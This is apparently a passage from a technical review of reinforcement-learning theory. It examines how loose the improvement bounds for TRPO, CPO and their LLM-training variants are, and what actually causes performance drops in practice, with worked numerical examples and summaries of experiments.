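The worst policy always goes to B and chooses the bad action there. Its return is −42.1, so no update from the old policy can lose more than about 42. Both of Schulman and colleagues' figures exceed that limit, so they rule out no possible loss. Their KL version is especially loose because it uses the inequality TV² ≤ KL, which is weaker than Pinsker's by a factor of two, in addition to the looseness for rare actions.

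Achiam and colleagues' bounds rule out some outcomes, but they are still far from the true figure. The surrogate's error is 0.159. Hölder's inequality doubles it, the lemma on the shift in state visits multiplies it by eleven, and the conversion to KL multiplies it by another 4.4. The resulting penalty is about 15, nearly a hundred times the true error.

The bounds can also identify steps that are certain to raise the return, provided the surrogate stays in the formula. Proposition 1 drops it, so its bound can never be positive. With average total variation, the guaranteed change in return is 0.027t − 3.44t², which is positive for t below about 0.008. Schulman and colleagues' version with total variation guarantees an improvement only for t below about 0.0005, and Kakade and Langford's 2002 theorem only below 0.000125. The certified range with the average is therefore about sixty times as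 wide as with the 2002 theorem. It is still conservative, because every step up to about 0.17 actually raises the return.

Kakade and Langford's 2002 theorem is exact in some problems, but its penalty depends on how often the agent follows the new policy, whatever that policy does. Achiam's newer bound is much tighter here because its penalty depends on how much the action probabilities change, and they change by only 1.6 percentage points on average between t = 0 and t = 1.

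### The remaining maximum

Achiam replaced the largest change in the policy with an average, but ε is still a maximum over all states. In the two-state example, ε comes entirely from state B, where the old policy spends 0.9 per cent of its time. In a problem with thousands of states, a single state that the agent has never visited could determine ε.

The value of ε also depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate the bound before choosing the update. *Align and Filter* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with delayed data, says the bound is hard to optimise exactly because this maximum is challenging to evaluate.

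One way around the difficulty is to replace ε with A_max, which depends only on the old policy. The new policy's average advantage in a state cannot exceed the largest advantage of a single action, so ε is at most A_max. But in the two-state example, this replaces an ε of 1.2 with an A_max of 9.9 and lowers Proposition 1's guarantee to −126, a loss three times the largest possible.

The 2016 note makes the same replacement in its proposed algorithm, which maximises

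L(π′) − 2γA_max/(1−γ)² × E[TV]

Every update of this kind is guaranteed not to lower the return, but the guarantee is of no practical use at ordinary discount factors. Changing the action probabilities in a state by a total variation of TV can raise the average advantage there by at most 2A_max × TV, so the surrogate is at most 2A_max/(1−γ) × E[TV]. The penalty is γ/(1−γ) times this maximum. When γ is above one half, the penalty therefore exceeds the surrogate for every policy that behaves differently in the states the agent visits, and the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is at least nine times the surrogate.

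Achiam recognised part of the problem and warned that a worst-case value of ε could make the steps too conservative and that a smaller guess could let performance fall. The note has no experiments.

Schulman and colleagues' penalty does not have this defect, even though it also uses A_max. The penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change, while the surrogate gain shrinks only in proportion to the change, so for a small enough step in a direction that improves the surrogate, the gain always exceeds the penalty. Achiam's original bound has the same property as long as ε can shrink with the step. ε is hard to calculate because it depends on the new policy, but without that dependence the bound could not guarantee any improvement.

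### Reading the guarantee

Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, meaning that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses the word the same way. This is a weak property, since a penalty a million times larger would also be zero for identical policies. The exactness that Kakade and Langford reported for their bound is a much stronger property.

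A negative bound is also no evidence that an update will do harm. In the sleep example, the TRPO step raises the probability of an early night on tired evenings to about 60 per cent, which gives an average advantage of 0.28 there. With ε = 0.28, Proposition 1 allows the return to fall by as much as 3.6. The return actually rises by about 1.3, and it could not have fallen, because the new policy's average advantage is positive in both states. Although ε measures an improvement here, it still enters the penalty because the formula uses absolute values, to allow for a new policy that visits its improved states less often.

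The guarantee limits how much performance each update can lose relative to the policy just before it. Over ten updates, the guaranteed limit on the total loss is the sum of the ten bounds, so the proof does not rule out a series of small losses adding up to a large one.

However, the losses need not accumulate. In the two-state example, the agent visits B more often after the bad update, so its new surrogate gives more weight to the mistakes it makes there. The next TRPO update takes t from 1 to about −0.08, and the return recovers to 0.087. Trips to B are then rare again and look worth taking, so the following update raises t to about 0.76 and the return drops to 0.02. With δ fixed at 0.01, the agent swings back and forth, with each swing well within what Proposition 1 allows.

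## Does the bound say anything useful at realistic settings?

At the settings that Achiam and colleagues chose for their own experiments, Proposition 1 allows losses far larger than any that could occur. They used a discount factor of 0.995 and a trust-region size of 0.01, so one update can lose up to

√(2 × 0.01) × 0.995/0.005² × ε ≈ 5,629ε

CPO uses the same formula to bound how far a cost can exceed its limit after an update. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe area. Its discounted total can never exceed 1/(1−0.995) = 200. An ε of 1 means that in some state the new policy's actions change the expected future cost by one unit. At that modest value, the formula allows an overshoot of 5,629, or 28 times the highest possible total. The cost limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10.

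Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 1 would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The action probabilities could then change by only about a thousandth of a percentage point on average, and each step would be about 5,600 times shorter than with δ = 0.01. If ε shrinks in proportion to the step length, a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ is enough, but the steps would still be 75 times shorter.

The problem gets worse as the discount factor rises, because the bound grows with the square of the number of steps that matter, while the return grows only linearly. The table assumes that the reward or cost at each step is between 0 and 1.

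| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Bound at δ = 0.01 | δ needed for a bound of 1, if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7ε | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,629ε | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000ε | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Some of the excess is easy to remove. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the lemma on state visits limits the total absolute difference between the two policies' state distributions to 28, but this total can never exceed 2 for any two probability distributions. Using 2 instead reduces the bound from 5,629ε to 400ε, which no longer depends on δ but is still twice the highest possible cost when ε = 1. At this discount factor, the KL limit improves on 400ε only when δ is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

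The bound is tighter for short tasks, but still too loose to be useful. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, an episode lasts 15 steps. There are eight bombs, and each one the agent collects adds 1 to the cost, so the cost cannot exceed 8. If the policy changes by the same amount at every step, then by the argument behind the bound, the cost could exceed its limit of 0.1 by about 15ε.

### A guide to what to limit

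The bound is more useful as a guide to designing updates than as a numerical guarantee. It supports limiting the average distance between two policies, which TRPO already did without a proof. It also shows that an update is riskier when the policy change is large, the horizon is long, or the new policy behaves very differently from the old one in any state. For example, lowering the discount factor from 0.995 to 0.99 cuts the bound to a quarter, although the agent then gives less weight to rewards in the distant future.

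Achiam and colleagues did not rely on the bound's numerical value either. They first derived an update that subtracts the full penalty and therefore never lowers the return. They then replaced the penalty with a trust region because the penalty is "quite steep" for discount factors close to 1 and would keep the steps small. The resulting algorithm has the form that the theory suggests, but its step size is chosen by experience.

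Dai and Gluzman observe that TRPO and its relatives perform best with discount factors near 1, where the existing bounds do not support their use. It is more plausible that the bounds are much too pessimistic about long horizons than that the algorithms are much riskier than they seem. The proof assumes that a changed action affects which states the agent visits from then on, but in many environments the effect soon fades.

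### Environments in which effects fade

Dai and Gluzman's refined bound replaces this assumption with a measure of how long effects last. They treat discounting as a random restart: at each step the agent continues with probability γ and otherwise returns to its starting point. The discounted state distribution is then the long-run distribution of this modified process, and mathematicians already had results on how such distributions respond to small changes. The new bound is

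J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 2γετ/(1−γ) × E[TV]

The coefficient τ is the largest total effect that one unit of disturbance to the state distribution can have over all later steps. It replaces one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) and is never larger than that factor. Dai and Gluzman also prove that no smaller coefficient would work for every possible change.

In the two-state example, a trip to B lasts one step, so τ is 0.98, compared with 10 for the old factor. Using τ raises the lower bound on the change in return from −3.4 to −0.31; the true change is −0.13. When the bound is computed from the KL limit instead of the exact policy change, using τ raises it from −15.3 to −1.5.

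At CPO's settings, the refined bound is about 28ετ. If the effect of a changed action fades almost at once, τ is about 1 and the bound is about 28ε. This is much smaller than the old bound of 5,629ε, but still large compared with a cost limit of 10. If the effect never fades, τ is close to 200 and the refined bound is roughly the same as the old one.

τ is hard to find because it depends on how the new policy moves through the environment, which the agent does not know before the update. Dai and Gluzman give a simpler upper limit on τ for an environment with n states, (n−1)/(1−γ|λ₂|), where λ₂ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix that reflects how slowly effects fade. With 1,000 states, λ₂ = 0.9 and γ = 0.995, this limit is about 9,600, far larger than the factor of 200 that τ was meant to improve on. The proof also requires a finite number of states, and *Processing Network Controls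 via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such bounds are not valid when the number is infinite. Dai and Gluzman's paper has no experiments.

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, drop discounting altogether and measure performance by the average reward per step. Their bound limits the fall in average reward after a trust-region update to

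√(2δ) × (κ−1) × ε

Here κ is Kemeny's constant for the new policy, which is the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a state picked at random in proportion to how often the policy visits it. This average is the same from every starting state. It is small when the agent can reach any state quickly, and Zhang and Ross conclude that a designer can choose a larger δ in such environments.

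κ grows with the number of states even when effects fade at once, which loosens the bound that uses it. If a policy makes each of 1,000 states equally likely to come next, wherever the agent is now, reaching a particular state takes 1,000 steps on average, so κ−1 is 999. Dai and Gluzman's coefficient is 1 in this case, because a disturbance disappears after one step. Their bound also covers average rewards, and they prove it is the tighter of the two.

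Zhang and Ross adapted TRPO to maximise the average reward and compared it with the original on three simulated robots, with 10 million steps of training and ten random seeds for each. They ran the original with several discount factors and used its best result in the comparison. On the simplest robot, HalfCheetah, the two versions performed about equally well. On the hardest, Humanoid, the average-reward version scored 50.1 per cent higher in runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913 per cent higher in runs of up to 10,000. It completed all 10,000 steps with every seed, while half of the original TRPO agents fell within about 450 steps.

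These results support optimising the quantity the designer cares about. They are not evidence that the new bound is tight, because the algorithm never calculates κ and still uses a δ that the user sets. The best discount factor for TRPO on Humanoid was only 0.95, which suggests a long horizon causes practical problems as well as theoretical ones.

### Adjusting the trust region during training

If no formula gives a usable δ in advance, an agent can instead adjust it by checking each prediction against the result. Zhao, Li and Wen (2019), in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*, brought this standard technique from numerical optimisation to reinforcement learning. After each proposed update, the agent calculates

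ratio = actual change in return / change predicted by the surrogate

If the ratio is high, the agent accepts the update and enlarges δ. If it is moderate, the agent accepts the update but keeps δ the same or reduces it. If it is low or negative, the agent goes back to the old policy and tries again with a smaller δ.

Suppose the agent accepts a step only if the ratio is at least 0.25, and halves δ after each rejection. In the two-state example, the first TRPO step has a ratio of −0.132/0.027, or about −5, so the agent rejects it. After six halvings, δ is about 0.00016, the ratio is about 0.4, and the return rises. The agent has found a suitable trust region for this problem without using ε or any information about how long effects last.

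With real data, both the old and new returns are noisy estimates, so Zhao and colleagues add the standard deviation of the measured returns to the predicted gain before taking the ratio. They prove that an idealised version converges to the best possible return under certain assumptions, and they report better results than TRPO and its successor PPO in some robot-control tasks and Atari games.

This method limits lasting damage more than immediate damage. The agent has to run the new policy to measure its return, so a harmful policy acts in the environment before the agent rejects it. This matters little in a simulator, but with a real robot the trial could cause the accident the designer wanted to prevent.

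### Responses of thousands of tokens

The problem of long horizons is extreme for language models. A model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward for the whole response, and training normally uses no discounting. With γ = 1 the original bounds are infinite, so researchers have derived versions in which the response length T replaces 1/(1−γ).

Li and colleagues first apply the coupling argument to tokens. If α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any token and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the resulting classical bound limits the surrogate's error to 2T(T−1)α².

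They then consider a response of 4,096 tokens and a largest KL of 0.0001 at any token. By Pinsker's inequality, α is at most 0.0071, so the bound allows an error of up to 1,677. The maximum reward is 1, and the true change in expected reward can never exceed 1. A bound above 1 can therefore prove that an update is an improvement only if the surrogate predicts an impossible gain.

Li and colleagues tighten the bound in several ways:

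- **A cap on the change in the text.** The probability that the preceding text has changed cannot exceed 1, but the classical argument lets it reach 29 by the last token.
- **Adding up KL first.** KL accumulates in proportion to the number of tokens. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the preceding text as a whole, instead of to each token, makes the shift grow only with the square root of the number of tokens.
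- **Measuring the whole response.** If most tokens barely change, the total expected KL is much smaller than T times the largest value. A total of 0.01 limits the shift to 0.071 at every position.
- **Measuring total variation directly.** This avoids the looseness of Pinsker's inequality. The example assumes a distance of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 between the distributions of whole responses.

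The third column below shows how short a response would have to be for the bound to fall to 1, with the other figures unchanged.

| Bound | Possible error at 4,096 tokens | Length at which the bound is about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 100 tokens |
| With the cap | 114 | 100 tokens |
| Adding up KL first | 35 | 383 tokens |
| Total KL of 0.01 | 8.2 | 500 tokens |
| Total variation measured directly | 4.1 | 1,000 tokens |

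Another version uses the average policy change at each position instead of the largest, which helps when a few positions account for most of the change. Li and colleagues take the smallest of all the bounds and call the result non-vacuous. Its value, 4.1, is 409 times smaller than the classical figure but still more than four times the largest possible change in reward.

At 4,096 tokens, the KL version would fall below 1 if the total KL were 0.00015 instead of 0.01. The total variation version would fall below 1 if both of its distances were slightly less than half as large. Even then, the bound would be useful only if it were smaller than the gain that the surrogate predicts. For example, a bound of 0.9 does not help if the predicted gain in average reward is 0.01.

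### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues' method, trust region masking, is meant to enforce the condition behind these bounds. At every token of each response, it calculates the KL between the policy that generated the text and the policy being trained. If the largest value in a response exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. Ignoring only the token that exceeded the threshold would not be enough, because the two policies would still differ there and the rest of the response would still follow from that token.

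The guarantee requires the KL to be below the threshold in every context the model could reach, but the method checks only the responses in the batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the method drops any response, the condition has failed and the bound does not apply. They therefore recommend using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70 per cent. Since even one rejection means the condition has failed, 70 per cent can only be a practical warning level.

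They also prove a version of the bound that doesn't need the global condition. In this version, the guaranteed gain is the surrogate's predicted gain minus three terms: the share of rejected responses, the distance between the two policies' distributions of whole responses, and an allowance for errors on the accepted responses. If the model rejects 30 per cent of responses, the surrogate must predict a gain of more than 0.3 before the bound can guarantee any improvement.

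The rule is biased against long responses because they have more tokens that could break the limit. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, the method accepts 96 per cent of 400-token responses but only 66 per cent of 4,096-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that score a response by its average change instead.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts per problem. They compared masking with PPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding a change once the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities moves outside a set range. Clipping made training less stable and lowered the score. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest KL or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest KL and 0.002 on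 the average failed when used alone but worked together.

The limit of 0.05 is 500 times the KL in the theoretical example. With 4,096 tokens and a total KL of 0.01, it would raise the bound from 8.2 to about 183. The experiments show that dropping these responses is useful, but the theory therefore guarantees nothing at the settings they use.

### Limiting individual tokens

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* keeps the response and blocks only certain tokens. It starts from a flaw in PPO's clipping, which depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although the probability has changed by only about one percentage point. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 19 points, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip the update,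 because the ratio is within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. The paper's method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), replaces the ratio with the total variation or KL divergence between the old and new policies at that token. It blocks an update only when this divergence is above a threshold and the update would push the sampled token's probability further from its old value.

The paper gives two bounds. The first is the classical one, with the square of the length. The second uses an average over the responses that the old policy writes:

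J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − 4R × E[sum of TV over all tokens]

where R is the largest absolute reward. This form has no maximum over states, so one rare context cannot determine it, and it grows only in proportion to the length. If every one of 4,096 tokens changes by 0.0071, the penalty is 116, far below 1,677. To bring it below 1, the average change per token would have to be less than 0.00006.

The average form of the bound can limit a loss but can never guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain is at most 2R times the sum in the penalty, which is half the penalty. The algorithm in Achiam's 2016 note had the same defect. The form that uses the maximum avoids it.

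The experiments are more informative about which changes do harm. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100 per cent. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even though language-model training uses very small learning rates. DPPO came close to a perfect score, but it failed when it measured the distance from a recalculated version of the old policy instead of the policy that had generated the text.

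A further test started with one of the unstable methods and blocked as few updates as possible. Training stayed stable when the test blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a response with a below-average reward, which were at most 0.5 per cent of all updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 let training collapse again. This agrees with the theory that a few large changes can cause most of the damage while barely affecting the average. But the threshold is far too large for the theory to give a useful guarantee. If every token could change by 0.5, the classical bound for 4,096 tokens would be more than 8 million.

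DPPO also learned faster and reached better final scores than two established methods in five larger runs, which used models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 training problems. One was a version of GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. A lightweight version of DPPO, which uses only the probability of the sampled token, performed about as well as one that tracked the 20 most likely tokens.

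*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one threshold for all tokens is wasteful. A change at token t can affect all T−t tokens that follow, so an early change adds much more to the error bound than a late one. The paper's method, CPPO, sets a stricter limit on early tokens than on late ones. At every point in a response, the weighted average of the changes so far must also stay below a second limit, b, so a response that has already drifted has less room to change further.

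With the same threshold c on total variation at every token, the budget reduces the bound from 2RT(T−1)c² to 2RT(T−1)cb. If b is a tenth of c, the bound falls from 1,677 to 168. It still grows with the square of the sequence length, and to get below 1 at 4,096 tokens, it would need an average change of about four millionths per token.

In the proof, this gain comes from the budget, not from treating early and late tokens differently. Loosening the limit on late tokens raises the guaranteed error, because the theorem uses the loosest limit in the response. If late tokens may change twice as much, b must be less than half of c for the bound to improve.

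Mao and colleagues compared CPPO with other token-level rules under matched training conditions, using the same approximation of total variation from the 20 most likely tokens. CPPO had the best average score on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME across several model sizes, and separate tests of its parts supported both the position-dependent limits and the budget. So the position-dependent limits seem to help in practice, even though they do not tighten the proved bound.

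Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* that many measures of distance besides KL and total variation can define a trust region with guaranteed improvement, provided the limit is small enough. Their bound keeps the maximum over states and the factor 1/(1−γ)², so it is no tighter at long horizons and is infinite without discounting. The choice of measure still affected scores in their experiments on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks. The best combination, which used KL and weighted each token's contribution by its probability under the old policy, raised the average score by 50 per cent in mathematics and 14 per cent in coding compared with standard GRPO.

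## What causes performance drops in practice?

Proposition 1 covers only losses from distribution shift. It assumes exact values for the surrogate gain and average KL of each step. In practice, the agent estimates the advantages, the gradient and the KL from a limited batch of experience, and it uses simplified formulas to find a step. Any of these approximations can make a permitted step reduce performance, even where distribution shift alone would not.

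### Computing the step

The linear and quadratic formulas behind a TRPO step are

surrogate gain ≈ gᵀx and average KL ≈ ½ xᵀFx

Here x is the change in the policy's parameters and g is the gradient of the surrogate. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each combination of parameter changes. The best step under these formulas is

x = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) × F⁻¹g

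For a network with 5,000 parameters, F has 25 million entries. TRPO avoids building it with the conjugate gradient method, which approximates F⁻¹g by multiplying a series of vectors by F. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough, and that they could calculate those products from a tenth of the batch without making the step much worse.

The quadratic approximation to the KL divergence is accurate only for small policy changes. Suppose an action has a probability of 1 per cent, given by the logistic function of one parameter. With a KL limit of δ = 0.01, the approximation allows the parameter to rise by 1.42, which raises the probability to 4 per cent. The true KL, with the old policy first, is then 0.017, well over the limit. The linear approximation to the surrogate can also fail, since a direction that improves the surrogate at first may worsen it further on.

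TRPO's final check, a backtracking line search, guards against both errors because it calculates the surrogate and the KL without the simplified formulas. In the logistic example, halving the step reduces the KL to 0.003. Schulman and colleagues report that without this search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

### Errors that the line search cannot catch

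The line search uses the same batch of data as the gradient, so it cannot detect a problem that is missing from that batch. This can happen in the two-state example if the penalty for the bad action in state B is 20 instead of 10. As before, raising the parameter t makes both B and the bad action more common. The exact surrogate now changes by about −0.09t, so an exact TRPO update would lower t.

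Suppose the agent instead estimates the surrogate from 1,000 states drawn from the old policy's state distribution. Only about nine are visits to B, where the bad action is rare, so 91 per cent of such batches contain no bad action. In those batches, the estimated surrogate rises by about 0.12t even if the agent has the exact advantage of every action it took, so the update raises t. A step to t = 1 is within the KL limit and passes the line search, but it lowers the return from 0.08 to −0.33.

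Larger batches reduce the risk. The update goes the wrong way in about 41 per cent of batches of 10,000 states, about 10 per cent of batches of 100,000, and almost no batches of a million.

Schulman and colleagues used very large batches in their 2015 experiments. Each run had 200 updates, and each update used 50,000 simulated steps for the swimming robot and a million for the hopping and walking robots, whose policies had between about 4,800 and 8,200 parameters. TRPO outperformed the natural policy gradient on the hopper and the walker, which is good evidence for a KL limit when data is plentiful but little evidence about small batches.

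The TRPO experiments are also weak evidence about individual updates. Schulman and colleagues say that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", but their learning curves for the robots show averages over five runs, which can hide a sharp drop in one of them. On each Atari game, Schulman and colleagues ran TRPO only once.

Noise in the advantage estimates can also cause performance drops. An agent usually estimates an action's advantage from the rewards that followed it, but those rewards also depend on later actions and on chance. If an ordinary action happens to precede a run of good luck, the update makes that action more likely. Schulman and colleagues' theorem doesn't account for this error. Their main remedy was again to average over a lot of data, but they also tested a variant called vine, which returns the simulator to a chosen state, tries several actions from it and uses the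 same random numbers after each one. This makes the comparison between actions much less noisy, but it needs many more simulated steps and a simulator that can restart from any state, so it can't be used on a physical robot.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Many later implementations of TRPO use much smaller batches. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the resulting errors for TRPO and PPO on three simulated robots, with the common batch size of about 2,000 steps. They compared ordinary gradient estimates with one from ten million steps, which they treated as the true gradient. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

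The ordinary estimates matched the true gradient poorly, and the match got worse on harder tasks and later in training. Sometimes the similarity was zero or negative. The agents still improved over training, so individual steps can be very inaccurate without preventing progress.

The advantage estimates were also poor. To reduce noise, the agent trains a second network to predict the value of each state and subtracts this prediction from the rewards it observes. On the walking robot, the predictions were off by about 50 per cent on average, but agents trained without them earned just over a tenth as much reward.

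Ilyas and colleagues then compared the surrogate with the true return on Humanoid, the hardest of the three tasks. They estimated the return from a million steps at each of many points around the current policy. Early in training, the surrogate and the return rose in roughly the same directions. Later, with ordinary batches, policy changes that raised the surrogate often lowered the return.

Calculating the TRPO step from far more data made the surrogate match the return much more closely. This suggests that most of TRPO's mismatch on this task came from limited data, since extra data does not correct distribution shift. PPO's steps still lowered the return with the extra data, so sampling error cannot fully explain PPO's drops. These comparisons come from plots of a few policies, so they do not show how much each cause contributes in general.

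### A trust region that allows for noise

Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, added sampling error to Achiam and colleagues' bound. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, the true gradient lies within a certain region around the estimate. The new bound assumes the worst gradient in that region, which adds a second penalty:

σ × Rₙ × √(xᵀΣx)

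Σ measures how much the gradient varies from sample to sample, and σ is a constant that limits how extreme the samples can be. Rₙ is roughly the square root of the ratio of parameters to samples. For 5,000 parameters and 95 per cent confidence, Rₙ is about 2.3 with 1,000 samples and 0.32 with 50,000. The bound still relies on the linear and quadratic formulas, so it is only approximate.

This penalty shows how limited data undermines the argument for improvement. The estimated surrogate gain may be smaller than its possible error, and the original bound does not account for that error.

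Their algorithm, UA-TRPO, therefore changes the shape of the trust region:

½ xᵀ(F + c Rₙ² Σ)x ≤ δ

The extra term shortens steps in directions where the gradient is noisy. Its effect shrinks as the batch grows, and with c = 0 the region is the same as TRPO's. As with TRPO, the form of the limit comes from theory, but its size does not. Queeney and colleagues chose δ by testing several values, and set c so that the average KL between successive policies was the same as in TRPO.

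UA-TRPO also corrects a problem with F. When a batch has far fewer samples than the policy has parameters, some parameter changes appear to have no effect on the KL because the batch contains no information about them. TRPO can then move far in those directions, so UA-TRPO considers only directions for which the data provides an estimate.

The experiments used four simulated robots, 50 random seeds and only 1,000 steps per update, which can be as little as one episode. Before the line search, almost 40 per cent of TRPO's proposed steps had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20 per cent had at least three times the intended amount. The line search corrected the size of these steps, but a shorter step in a poor direction is still inefficient. UA-TRPO's proposed steps were generally close to the intended size.

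On the hopper, the average score of the worst fifth of TRPO runs fell as training went on. The worst fifth of UA-TRPO runs matched or beat the worst fifth of TRPO runs throughout training on all four robots. UA-TRPO's average performance was significantly better than TRPO's on the hopper and about the same on the other three. A further test added noise of one standard error to each component of the gradient, in the opposite direction to the estimate. UA-TRPO then scored 98 per cent higher than TRPO on HalfCheetah and 66 per cent higher on the walker.

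Both methods changed the policy by the same average KL, so these results are good evidence that sampling error causes some of TRPO's poor runs. They do not show which correction helped most, because UA-TRPO changes the shape of the trust region, calculates the step differently, and averages its estimates of F and Σ over several updates.

### Sudden failures after a single update

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how often one update causes a large drop for PPO, TD3 and SAC, though not for TRPO. They took 600 policies from different stages of training. From each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with different data, and measured the return after every one.

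For many policies, up to about 10 per cent of updates led to a return less than half the most common return. Policies with similar average returns could differ greatly in how often this happened. In one pair of hopping policies, the less reliable one had a faster but unstable gait.

The failures were usually sudden. Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies, each produced by a single TD3 update to the same starting policy. The two earned rewards at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. On the walking robot, the misstep ended the episode. On HalfCheetah, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

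Proposition 1's pessimistic factor of 1/(1−γ) allows for environments like this, where one changed action can affect all later rewards. The measurements do not test the proposition itself, because Rahn and colleagues removed the randomness from the policies before measuring their returns. If two deterministic policies choose even slightly different actions in a state, the total variation distance there is 1, the largest possible value.

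Better gradient estimates would not prevent every failure of this kind. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, by Wang et al. (2023), traces some training failures to returns that change so irregularly with the parameters that the graph is a fractal. The gradient then poorly predicts the effect of even a small step. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) likewise concludes that training would remain difficult with perfect gradients because of how the return depends on the parameters.

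One remedy is to test each update before keeping it. Rahn and colleagues modified TD3 to try out many possible next updates from each new policy. The algorithm rejected the new policy if the worst of these led to much lower returns than the worst updates from the current policy. After only 40 steps, this had reduced the risk of large drops more than ordinary TD3 training did. But the method needs many extra trials and, like Zhao and colleagues' adjustable trust region, has to run harmful policies before it can reject them.

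Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a remedy for PPO that needs less computation. They trained a network to predict the distribution of possible returns instead of the average, and lowered the estimated advantage where this distribution had high kurtosis, meaning that extreme outcomes were unusually likely. The table shows the standard deviation of the return after a single update, averaged over ten seeds. The last column shows how closely variation in PPO's value predictions tracked variation in its actual returns.

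| Task | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Kurtosis penalty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 | 0.20 |

The penalty reduced the spread by 75 per cent on Walker2D but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues argue that PPO is unstable where its value function predicts returns poorly. The correlations fit this explanation, but four tasks are too few to establish it. The results do confirm that the return can still vary widely after a single PPO update.

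The training method also affects how fragile a policy is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports how much random noise could be added to a policy's parameters before it lost the ability to do a task. Evolution strategies train a policy by testing randomly altered copies of it. Policies trained this way tolerated between 2.2 and 5.7 times as much noise as policies trained with PPO, depending on the definition of failure. The tasks were simple control problems and grid worlds, so the figures may not apply to walking robots.

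### How much does the trust region explain?

One explanation for TRPO's stability is that its trust region works as intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that TRPO keeps the average KL within its limit on Humanoid, both on the data used in the update and on separate data from the same policy. A batch of about 2,000 steps was therefore enough to control the average.

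PPO also kept the average KL low, but every algorithm in the study, including PPO, exceeded the limit on probability ratios that PPO's clipping is meant to enforce. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping does not limit the size of the first step. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and other optimiser details.

The other explanation is that such details matter more. The standard PPO code included additions that the TRPO code lacked, such as scaling the rewards, initialising the networks in a particular way and reducing the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without these additions, training at least 80 agents for each result. The table gives the average reward.

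| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Humanoid, the additions raised TRPO's reward by 76 per cent, while plain PPO scored only 15 per cent higher than plain TRPO. PPO without clipping did better than PPO without the additions on all three tasks. The additions therefore explain much of the difference in reward that people had attributed to the algorithms.

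Limits on update size may still matter despite these results. The researchers tuned each version separately, and the best learning rates for PPO without clipping were five to eight times lower than for standard PPO. The lower rates probably helped keep updates small, as a trust region would. The table also reports average rewards, which are a poor measure of sudden drops. The evidence supports some limit on each update, but it does not show that TRPO's particular limit is essential. Batch size and implementation details also matter.

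There is less evidence on the best value of δ. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the settings with the highest reward, they chose 0.04 for Walker2d, 0.07 for Humanoid and 0.13 for Hopper. These values are four to thirteen times the 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used, even though Engstrom and colleagues' batches were far smaller. A larger δ can increase average reward even though it makes each update riskier.

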